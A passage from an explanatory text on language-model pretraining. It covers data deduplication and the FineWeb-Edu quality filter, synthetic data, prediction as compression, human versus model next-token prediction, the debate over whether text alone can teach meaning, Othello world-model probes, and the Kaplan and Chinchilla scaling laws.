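Pages that share 85 percent of their sequences have a 98.8 percent chance of matching. The chance is 77 percent for pages that share 75 percent of their sequences, and about 5 percent for pages that share half.

Penedo and colleagues found that removing more duplicates did not always give better models, contrary to their expectations. They first removed duplicates across all 96 of the archive's snapshots, from newest to oldest. This removed up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots and barely improved the models. They then trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had discarded from it, after removing duplicates within the discarded text. The discarded text gave the better model. The kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. In the end they removed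 duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

They made most of these decisions by training more than 70 models on different versions of the data and comparing them on eight benchmarks. Those benchmarks consist of questions with known correct answers, such as the exam questions in MMLU. So labels influence pretraining indirectly, by helping developers decide which text the model learns to predict, even though they are never used to correct its predictions.

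### How a quality filter learns what to keep

Developers can't use rules about punctuation to separate good explanations from bad ones, so they train a filter on ratings of quality. Penedo and colleagues used the best-known filter of this kind to make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller collection of educational pages.

They began by writing instructions for scoring a page from 0 to 5. A page earns one point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, a second for covering material relevant to education, even superficially, and a third for being suitable for teaching and introducing key ideas from the school curriculum. It earns a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter, "including exercises and solutions", and a fifth if it is outstanding. The instructions specify school-level material because the researchers didn't want the filter to favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts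 of scientific papers.

They then gave these instructions to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, along with 460,000 web pages. For each page, the model wrote a short justification and a score. Running such a large model on the whole web would be far too expensive, so the researchers used its scores to train a much smaller one. An existing network turned each page into a list of numbers, and a single new layer weighted those numbers to reproduce Llama's score. They trained this layer on 410,000 of the rated pages and kept 50,000 for testing. They then ran the small model over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, rounded the scores and kept the pages with at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

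The final run took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, or $18,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. By contrast, *LittleLearner* (2026), which sorted text by school grade, estimated that having a large model label all of FineWeb-Edu would cost about $46 million, even at the relatively low prices of Google's Gemini Flash.

All the ratings used to train the filter came from a language model, Llama. The paper reports that the filter had an F1 score of 82 percent on the test pages (F1 penalises both missing good pages and letting bad ones through). This score was calculated against Llama's ratings, so it measures how well the filter imitates Llama. It doesn't measure how often a teacher would agree with the filter or with Llama. People contributed the scoring instructions and the cut-off of 3. They also contributed indirectly, through the human writing and the post-training that shaped Llama.

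Later projects used the same method for other languages, with the same division of labour. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) had a newer Llama model score 500,000 German pages, and added separate ratings for how coherent and how informative each page was. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used human ratings for only 50 Romanian pages. It added 50 translated pages that the FineWeb-Edu filter had already scored, and used all 100 to choose a model to rate the rest. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) still selects training pages using the original FineWeb-Edu instructions, a few paragraphs that someone wrote in 2024, and adds only information about the language.

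Penedo and colleagues trained identical models on 350 billion tokens from each of the filtered and unfiltered collections. Filtering raised the score on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent, where guessing would give 25, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. This may partly be because the filter's instructions favor pages that resemble the tests, with school subjects and worked exercises.

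The filtered text also made the models worse at predicting other kinds of writing. These are their perplexities on several sources:

| Source | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

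Both models predict African American English much less well than the other sources, and filtering more than doubled the perplexity on it. The researchers asked for pages useful in a school and gave no instruction to remove dialect, but the pages that passed contained less of the language people use on Twitter. Whether those pages are higher quality depends on what the model is for.

### Text written by models

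Developers now also train on synthetic text, as the K2 Team did, partly because good human text is limited. The program still creates the correct answers by shifting the text one token, but those answers are now whatever the generating model wrote. If that model rewrites an encyclopedia article and gets a date wrong, training rewards the next model for predicting the wrong date.

A model can't improve just by training on its own output. Suppose it gives three possible tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and writes text by drawing from them. Over many samples, the tokens occur 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. The average gradient on the scores, predicted minus observed, is then:

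(0.5, 0.3, 0.2) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = (0, 0, 0)

Samples from the model itself push it in different directions, but the pushes cancel out on average. Synthetic text can help only if it differs from what the model would have written anyway. Developers can make it differ by giving the generator a good source document to rewrite, using a stronger model as the generator, or checking the output and discarding the failures.

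*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) gets the extra information from links between documents. Two articles may explain the same idea in different ways, but standard pretraining doesn't model the relationship between them. The paper trains a generator on such relationships, uses it to write new documents based on existing ones, and adds these to the training text. It tests the method on a 3-billion-parameter model with up to a trillion tokens, in a comparison with equal computation.

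Synthetic text weakens the claim that pretraining uses no labels. If a post-trained assistant wrote the text, people's examples and preferences have already shaped how the assistant explains things and what it leaves out. A new model that learns to predict this text during pretraining picks up some of those habits.

### How much has better data contributed?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data might account for most of the progress in pretraining that researchers often credit to better algorithms. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that tried to separate the effects of algorithms and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2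 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, text that a classifier picked out as likely to improve a model.

They measured how much less computation a newer dataset or recipe needed to reach the same score. At their largest scale, switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from 2019 to 2025 models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains were fully independent, changing both should have cut it by a factor of about 44. Patel and Han estimate that changing both cuts it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15 over six years. Either the gains overlap a good deal or the estimates are rough, and with so few training runs it is hard to tell which.

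The experiment was also very small, with its largest runs using 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations. The largest K2-Horizon model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 200,000 times as many. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also point out that many improvements to models made it possible to train much larger ones without the process breaking down, and were never meant to save computation at a small scale.

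The result depends on the tests, too. Because the datasets differed, Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English, rather than by their loss on one fixed collection of text. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, scored much lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText. A test of programming or legal knowledge might well have reversed the ranking.

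## What must a model learn in order to predict text well?

Text contains regularities because people who write follow rules of spelling and grammar, report facts, do arithmetic and try to get something from their readers. A model that learns one of these regularities gives more probability to the tokens that follow from it, which lowers its loss. This is the main reason to expect next-token prediction to teach a model about more than word order.

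Take a short passage about an imaginary museum exhibit:

> The letters in the glass case are by a nurse from Tupelo, Mississippi. She was born in January 1935 and died in August 1977, aged 42.

Suppose the tokenizer splits "Tupelo" into "Tup" and "elo". Four of the tokens then depend on quite different things:

| Next token | What helps to predict it | A likely wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| are | Grammar: the subject is "letters", not "case" | is |
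| elo | Spelling: how the town's name continues | ac (as in "Tupac") |
| Mississippi | A fact: the state Tupelo is in | Tennessee |
| 42 | A calculation: 1977 − 1935, with the birthday already past | 41 |

The nurse is invented, so no model can have memorised her age. A model that has learned only how often each age appears in obituaries might give "42" a probability of 1 percent. A model that works out her age by subtraction might give it 95 percent, which lowers the loss on that token by ln(0.95/0.01), or about 4.6 nats.

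The loss is the same however the model comes to give the correct age a probability of 95 percent. It could memorise the answers for common pairs of years, but there are thousands of pairs, and a rule for subtraction also covers the ones missing from the training text. A model that learns the rule therefore predicts held-out text better. Training may still produce a shortcut instead, such as spreading the probability over every age from 40 to 45.

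A model also predicts text better if it can infer the writer's aims from the earlier text. For example, a letter of complaint often ends with a request for a refund, while a letter of thanks almost never does. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare this kind of learning to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement.

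### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, and theSize of the compressed file is a measure of how much regularity the model has captured. If the model assigns probability *p* to a token, a program can store that token in about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten.

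These amounts are rarely whole numbers, so a method called arithmetic coding stores the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. Take the earlier three-token text, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5:

1. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. The actual first token gets a fifth of the range, say from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. It divides that fifth among all possible second tokens. The actual one gets a twentieth of it, say from 0.41 to 0.42.
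3. The third token gets half of what is left, say from 0.410 to 0.415.

The final range is 0.005 wide, which is the probability of the whole text. The program needs enough binary digits to identify a point inside that range. The eight digits 01101001 are enough, because every binary fraction that begins with them lies between 0.4101 and 0.4141. The ideal length is −log<sub>2</sub> 0.005, or 7.64 bits. To recover the text, a decoder runs the same model, checks which token's range contains the number, adds that token to the context and repeats.

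With exact arithmetic, arithmetic coding produces a compressed file less than two bits larger than the model's total loss in bits, however long the text is. Training a model to predict is therefore the same as training it to compress. No program can shrink every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so any saving has to come from regularities in the data.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this method to test Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters that had trained mainly on text. They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, photographs, recorded speech and random data, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. For comparison they ran ordinary compression programs, of which the best on all four was LZMA2, the one in 7-Zip. The figures are percentages of the original size:

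| Data | LZMA2 | Chinchilla | Chinchilla, counting its parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 23.0 | 8.3 | 14,008 |
| Photographs, in grey | 57.9 | 48.0 | 14,048 |
| Speech | 29.9 | 21.0 | 14,021 |
| Random | 100.0 | 100.8 | 14,101 |

(The paper's abstract gives even better results for Chinchilla on photographs and speech, 43.4 and 16.4 percent.) A small transformer trained only on Wikipedia also did well on Wikipedia, compressing it to 17 percent of its original size, but it more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech. Delétang and colleagues think the large models did better because they can pick up the patterns of unfamiliar data within a single piece, without changing their parameters. Chinchilla's predictions did improve as it got further into each piece.

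The last column includes the model's size because the decoder needs the model too. If the size weren't counted, anyone could appear to compress a file to almost nothing by storing it inside the program. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, far more than it could save by compressing one gigabyte of data.

Later work suggests that the results on sound are less general than they seemed. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, point out that the earlier tests used only low-quality 8-bit sound. They tried Llama 2, another model trained on text, on twelve test sets, nine of them at higher quality. It did worse on eleven of the twelve than FLAC, the standard program for compressing sound without loss. Models they trained on sound beat FLAC at 8 and 16 bits but lost to it at 24, possibly because the extra bits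 are mostly noise.

The results on text have held up much better. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) repeated the test with Qwen3 models on English news articles published a year after the models came out, so the models can't have memorised them. The ordinary compression program zstd needed 2.47 bits per byte, while the smallest Qwen3 model needed 0.80 and the largest one tested needed 0.60. On *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language, the largest model needed 1.87. Counting the model's parameters as part of the compressed size again makes the score much worse on small files, and Greene estimates that the smallest model would beat zstd only on collections of more than 2.88 gigabytes.

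The trained parameters don't have to be sent. The encoder and decoder can start with identical models and, after each stretch of text, train on it in the same way, so the models stay identical. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) uses this method on the same gigabyte of Wikipedia that Delétang and colleagues used. It starts from a 4.33-megabyte pretrained model and expands it to 163 million parameters, which keep learning as the file is compressed. It reduced the file to 105.4 megabytes, or 10.5 percent of its original size, including the starting model and the decoder. In September 2026 this was the second-best score on a benchmark that has run for more than 20 years. Chinchilla's 8.3 percent left out 140 gigabytes of parameters. Because *tufazip*'s figure includes the starting model, it shows that the saving on text doesn't depend on ignoring the model's size.

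A compression score doesn't show which regularities a model has learned, because a bit saved in predicting a closing bracket counts the same as one saved in predicting a date of death. Whether a lower total means a more capable model is a separate question.

### People against models

Shannon measured how well people predict text decades before any model was good enough to compare with them. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a letter and leaving out punctuation. After each guess, the person learned the correct letter. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69 percent. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables.

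Shannon then replaced each correct guess with a dash, which removed most of the letters. He imagined an identical twin of the guesser, who would always make the same guesses and so could restore every letter. In arithmetic coding, the decoder's copy of the model serves the same purpose.

In another version, the person kept guessing until they got the letter right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. When people could see the previous 100 letters, their first guess was right in 80 cases out of 100. Shannon used the guess counts to set limits on the entropy of English. The twin could rebuild the text from the counts alone, so the entropy of the text can't exceed the entropy of the counts, which was 1.3 bits per letter. For the lower limit, he treated the results as a mixture of cases in which one letter was certain, two were equally likely, three were equally likely, and so on. This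 gave 0.6 bits per letter, and he proved that the true entropy can't be lower than this limit if the guesser is ideal. The sample was small, and Shannon warned of considerable sampling error.

A later paper, *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, put the figure below about 1.1 bits per character, which no language model had reached at the time. Greene's 0.60 bits per byte is now at the bottom of Shannon's range. The comparison is loose because Greene's news articles had capitals and punctuation and the model could see much more than 100 letters, but models have almost certainly caught up.

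More direct comparisons suggest that they overtook people some time ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token of ordinary web text, 18,530 times in all. They were right 29 percent of the time, against 56 percent for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every one of them. Practice didn't help much, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses still scored between 26 and 32 percent. (These scores are lower than Shannon's because a token is often a whole word, and letters in the middle of a word are easy.)

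Part of the gap comes from the unfamiliar way tokenizers split text. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. They also tried to estimate people's perplexity by asking them for the relative odds of the real next token and one generated by a small GPT-2 model. People did worse than that model here too, but the test probably underestimates them, because people are bad at giving accurate odds and some found the scoring confusing.

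Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute models' lead over people at predicting text to memory. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Many readers of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" don't know that the next word is "Tupelo", or have forgotten. Models also have nearly perfect recall of earlier text. When a passage appears twice, they give the words of the repeat a probability close to one, while people predict it much less well. Until about 2022, the better a model predicted text, the better its probabilities matched how long people spent reading each word. Because of models' superior memory, that relationship has since reversed.

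On a different test, however, larger models were generally more accurate at ranking the words people used to complete sentences. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 3,085 unfinished sentences, each of which at least 100 people had completed with one word. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The best model's correlation with people's answers was still only about 0.49, and it gave a probability of only about a quarter to words that three quarters of people had given.

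Jacobs and Grobol regard this as poor calibration, but it may partly reflect a difference between the tasks. People asked to finish a sentence tend to give the obvious word, while the model learned from text whose writers may have put an adjective there or deliberately chosen a less obvious word.

### Are models limited to the ability of the people they predict?

Predicting text well and writing it well are different skills. A writer needs only one good continuation, but a predictor has to spread its probability correctly over all the plausible ones. This is how a small GPT-2 could beat people at prediction while writing much less coherently than they do.

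Still, training on human text doesn't limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote it. The text comes from millions of people, and predicting all of it well requires covering more subjects than any one of them knows. Some text is also much harder to predict than to write. Suppose a worksheet says "8,051 = 83 × 97". The teacher could multiply 83 by 97 to write this, but a model predicting from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to factor it. A chemist can report the boiling point of a new compound by reading a thermometer, but a model that predicted the number reliably would need more information about the compound than the chemist did.

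The lowest possible loss requires abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text, but training won't necessarily produce them. Suppose a model can't factor 8,051 but can narrow the next number down to ten equally likely candidates. Its loss on that token is 2.3 nats. In a training batch of two million tokens, that adds about a millionth of a nat to the average loss, so correcting it would barely lower the loss. The network also has a fixed number of layers to compute each token, and some calculations need more steps than those layers allow.

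A model may be more capable than its predictions show. If the text so far records a chess game between two weak players, the best prediction of the next move is often a bad move. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting what these players would do, so predicting stronger moves would raise its loss.

### Can text alone teach meaning?

A model could predict text very well and, on some views, still not understand any of it. The best-known argument for this view is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it gets, because its training data doesn't include what speakers intend to communicate.

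Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict what one of them would reply, and eventually it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply convincingly with praise, which has worked before. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus will fail here, because it can't connect "stick" or "bear" to anything.

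They argue similarly that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub can't learn what a program does if it never sees one run. They acknowledge that programmers publish tests that state the correct output for a given input, but reply that a learner would need its developers to equip it to recognise such tests. This reply looks weak for next-token prediction, because the expected output is another token to predict, like the "56" on the arithmetic worksheet, so no one has to point it out to the model.

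Asking today's assistants about sticks and bears can't settle whether a model can learn meaning from text alone, because many assistants have also trained on images or on the results of running code. Bender and Koller accept that a system with such extra information could learn some meaning.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that Bender and Koller's argument has no implications for how well a model will do on text-only tasks. A translation program could build a detailed internal model of the world from text alone and use it to interpret every sentence, and it would still count as working without meaning under their definition.

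Piantadosi and Hill reject the definition. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such thing exists. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, because its role in paying for a letter's delivery makes it a stamp. On this view, a word's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, and text contains much evidence about those relations. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus is missing something, such as what a coconut looks like, but they see this as one part of the concept.

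*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that models' words may have meaning even if meaning requires a link to things in the world. Many philosophers hold that a word refers to something because of its history. Someone who has never been to Tupelo can still talk about it, because the name reached them through a chain of people that leads back to the town. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer too. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also observes that people had already connected the words to the world, but concludes that models therefore avoid the problem of making that connection instead of solving it.

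*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) takes a mathematical approach to the dispute. It analyzes when a learner could reproduce the meanings of a language by seeing which statements people assert. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. If values can change with context, as they do for "she" and "here", then for some languages no program could do it. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't settle how much of English a model can learn.

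### Looking for a world inside the model

Researchers can test part of this by checking whether a model trained only on text forms an internal representation of what the text describes. The standard example is the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps and flips some of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole board.

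*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT model to predict the next move from lists of moves in a board game. The model was given neither the board nor the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate small network, to work out the state of every square from the numbers inside the model, and it did so with high accuracy. When they changed those numbers to represent a different board position, the model's predicted moves could change to match.

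The second experiment is more convincing because a powerful enough probe might compute the board from the list of moves rather than read it from the model. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives the same warning about reading unchosen options out of a model. This was a serious concern in the original study, where only nonlinear probes worked well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed it. The earlier probes classified discs as black or white, but the model represents them as "mine" or "yours", which swap at every turn. With those categories, a weighted sum of the model's internal state was enough to read the board, and adding a list of numbers to that state was enough to change the board it represented. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models,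 with accuracy of up to 99 percent.

Ordinary text describes a much messier world than Othello, which is tiny and has exact rules, but there is some evidence from larger models too. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites the finding that Llama 2 represents places and dates so that simple weighted sums can recover their position in space and time. But such internal maps can be unreliable. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites models that fail to track a changing situation over several steps, and models that break down when the structure of a problem changes. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) notes an argument that a model may hold such information but be unable to use it in later predictions.

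None of these experiments explains why prediction should organise a model's internal numbers in a useful way. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proposes a mathematical explanation. In the models Wang considers, each token *v* has a list of numbers E<sub>v</sub>, and the model condenses the context into another list, Θ. The probability of a token depends on how well the two match:

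probability of v ∝ e<sup>E<sub>v</sub> · Θ</sup>

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. As in Bengio and colleagues' network, similar lists lead to similar probabilities, so an accurate model can give similar lists only to tokens that occur in similar contexts. Wang proves that, under certain conditions, tokens that occur in similar contexts also get similar lists, so the distances between the lists reflect the differences between the tokens' contexts. In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, the distances between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, even though the model was trained without group labels. Wang also shows when such a model can classify text using a weighted sum and relatively few labels, as the first GPT did.

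The proof assumes unlimited training text, and its guarantee is weak for rare words. The possible error is √(ε/p), where ε is the model's prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer of the two tokens. If ε is 0.0001 and that token makes up 1 percent of the text, the possible error is 0.1 out of a maximum of 1. At 0.01 percent, a frequency most words don't exceed, the possible error is 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

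Words that appear in similar contexts don't always have similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold" occur in many of the same sentences, and the octopus could learn that "coconut" and "mango" appear in similar messages without being able to recognize either fruit.

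## Why does the loss keep falling with more data, parameters and computation?

A model learns common patterns first, such as when to write "are" and when to write "is". It learns that Tupelo is in Mississippi only if the town comes up often enough in the training text and the network has enough parameters to store the fact. With more text and more parameters it can learn rarer patterns, and each one lowers the loss a little. Text is varied enough that developers have always been able to lower the loss further by scaling up.

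Next-token prediction also makes it easy to add text and computation. Every token in the text supplies an answer to train on, so no one has to label it. Many chips can compute the corrections for a batch at the same time, but training steps must run one after another. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the useful batch size roughly doubles for every 13 percent drop in loss. They estimated that a developer with ten times the computation needs only about 7 percent more steps.

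### The first scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they plotted loss against model size with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. The same happened for the amount of text. A straight line on such a chart is a power law:

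loss = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup>

loss = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D)<sup>0.095</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first formula applies when there is plenty of text, and the second when the model is large enough. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.95, whatever the model's starting size. The network's shape mattered much less. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent.

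The type of network did matter. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but predicted later ones less well.

These formulas can't hold forever, because they take the loss towards zero, and the loss can't fall below the entropy of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They suggested that 1.7 might be close to the entropy of text, but warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten.

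Developers had to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Each token requires two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four to work backwards through the network. For a fixed amount of computation, doubling the model's size therefore means halving the text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for the next two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

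### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and analysed them in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for several different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss for each amount of computation.
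2. They fixed nine amounts of computation and trained models of many sizes with each. Very small models had too few parameters and very large ones got too little text, so the loss was lowest somewhere in between. They found that point by fitting a parabola.
3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

The 1.69 is an estimate of the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Halving the second term takes about 8 times the parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times the text.

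To test their conclusions, they trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. The formula gives these losses, in nats per token:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

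Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.031 nats, but its smaller training set raises it by 0.088. Chinchilla did have the lower loss on every part of the Pile, although Hoffmann and colleagues caution that its larger training set may have contained some of the test text. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it cost much less to run.

The formula also gives the best division of computation. Suppose a developer makes the model 1 percent larger and cuts the text by 1 percent. The size term shrinks by 0.34 percent and the data term grows by 0.28 percent. At the best division these two changes cancel:

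0.34 × size term = 0.28 × data term

Solving this for N shows that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.45. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommended increasing parameters and text in about equal proportion, roughly tripling each when computation grows tenfold.

But Chinchilla doesn't satisfy the equation. The left side is 0.028 and the right side is 0.046, so by this formula it should have been smaller and had more text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed the inconsistency. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. They recovered 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

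L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43 / D<sup>0.3658</sup>

Chinchilla's loss is now 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97, and both sides of the equation are about 0.028. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also made the published formula less accurate.

The correction also makes Chinchilla seem closer to a perfect predictor, lowering its estimated KL divergence from 0.25 nats to 0.16. Both figures depend on an entropy estimate made by extrapolating a fitted curve to infinitely large models and datasets, so small changes in the fit change the estimate considerably.

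Researchers still use the formula but continue to find problems with it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic biases in the parabola method, which is probably the most widely used of the three. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas and usually predicts held-out runs better. On one published collection of runs, its error when extrapolating to larger models was 0.47, compared with 1.48 for the Chinchilla formula, but the errors were nearly the same for the most distant runs (2.32 and 2.46).

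### Why the two studies disagreed

In Kaplan and colleagues' final analysis, the best model size grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.73, compared with about 0.50 in Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually reduce the learning rate during a run, but Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model, so shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

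Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time. They began with the version before Kaplan's team had adjusted for batch size, which had an exponent of 0.88. On one set of web text they found:

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
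| Also counting the output layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the batch size and learning rate for each model, with no decay | 0.50 |

The output layer accounts for up to about 90 percent of the computation in the smallest models but only about 10 percent in the larger ones, so leaving it out of the count distorts the trend. Kaplan's warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate gradually rises, was so long that small models needed extra text to get through it. This made text look less important for larger models than it was. Hoffmann attributed the disagreement with Kaplan to the learning-rate schedule, but changing the schedule moved the exponent by only 0.03.

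Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They took the Chinchilla formula, left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, as Kaplan had, and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan used. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Kaplan's figure already included a correction for batch size, so they had a smaller gap to explain than Porian and colleagues. Both papers support Hoffmann's conclusion but not his explanation of the disagreement.

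### Training past the optimum

Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But developers also pay to run the model, so they now train smaller models on much more text. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) lists about 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. That is more than 200 tokens per parameter.

By the corrected formula, such a model has a loss of about 1.93. The same computation could train a model of 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.92. The larger model would cost about three times as much to run, for an improvement of 0.01 nats. (The formula comes from much smaller runs on other data, so this is only a rough comparison.)

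### Why a power law?

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model learns separate skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills help predict many tokens, but most help with very few. If the frequency of the *k*-th most common skill is proportional to 1/*k*<sup>α+1</sup>, and the model learns the most common skills first, then after *n* skills the loss above the minimum is proportional to 1/*n*<sup>α</sup>. The loss therefore follows a power law even though the model learns each skill all at once.

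The theory predicts a relationship between the exponents for model size and data, which researchers can check. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters can learn ten times as many skills, and the exponent for model size is α. Adding text helps less, because the model has to see each skill a minimum number of times and each new skill is rarer than the last. If α is 0.34, ten times the text provides enough examples for only about 5.6 times as many skills. The exponent for data should therefore be α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than α.

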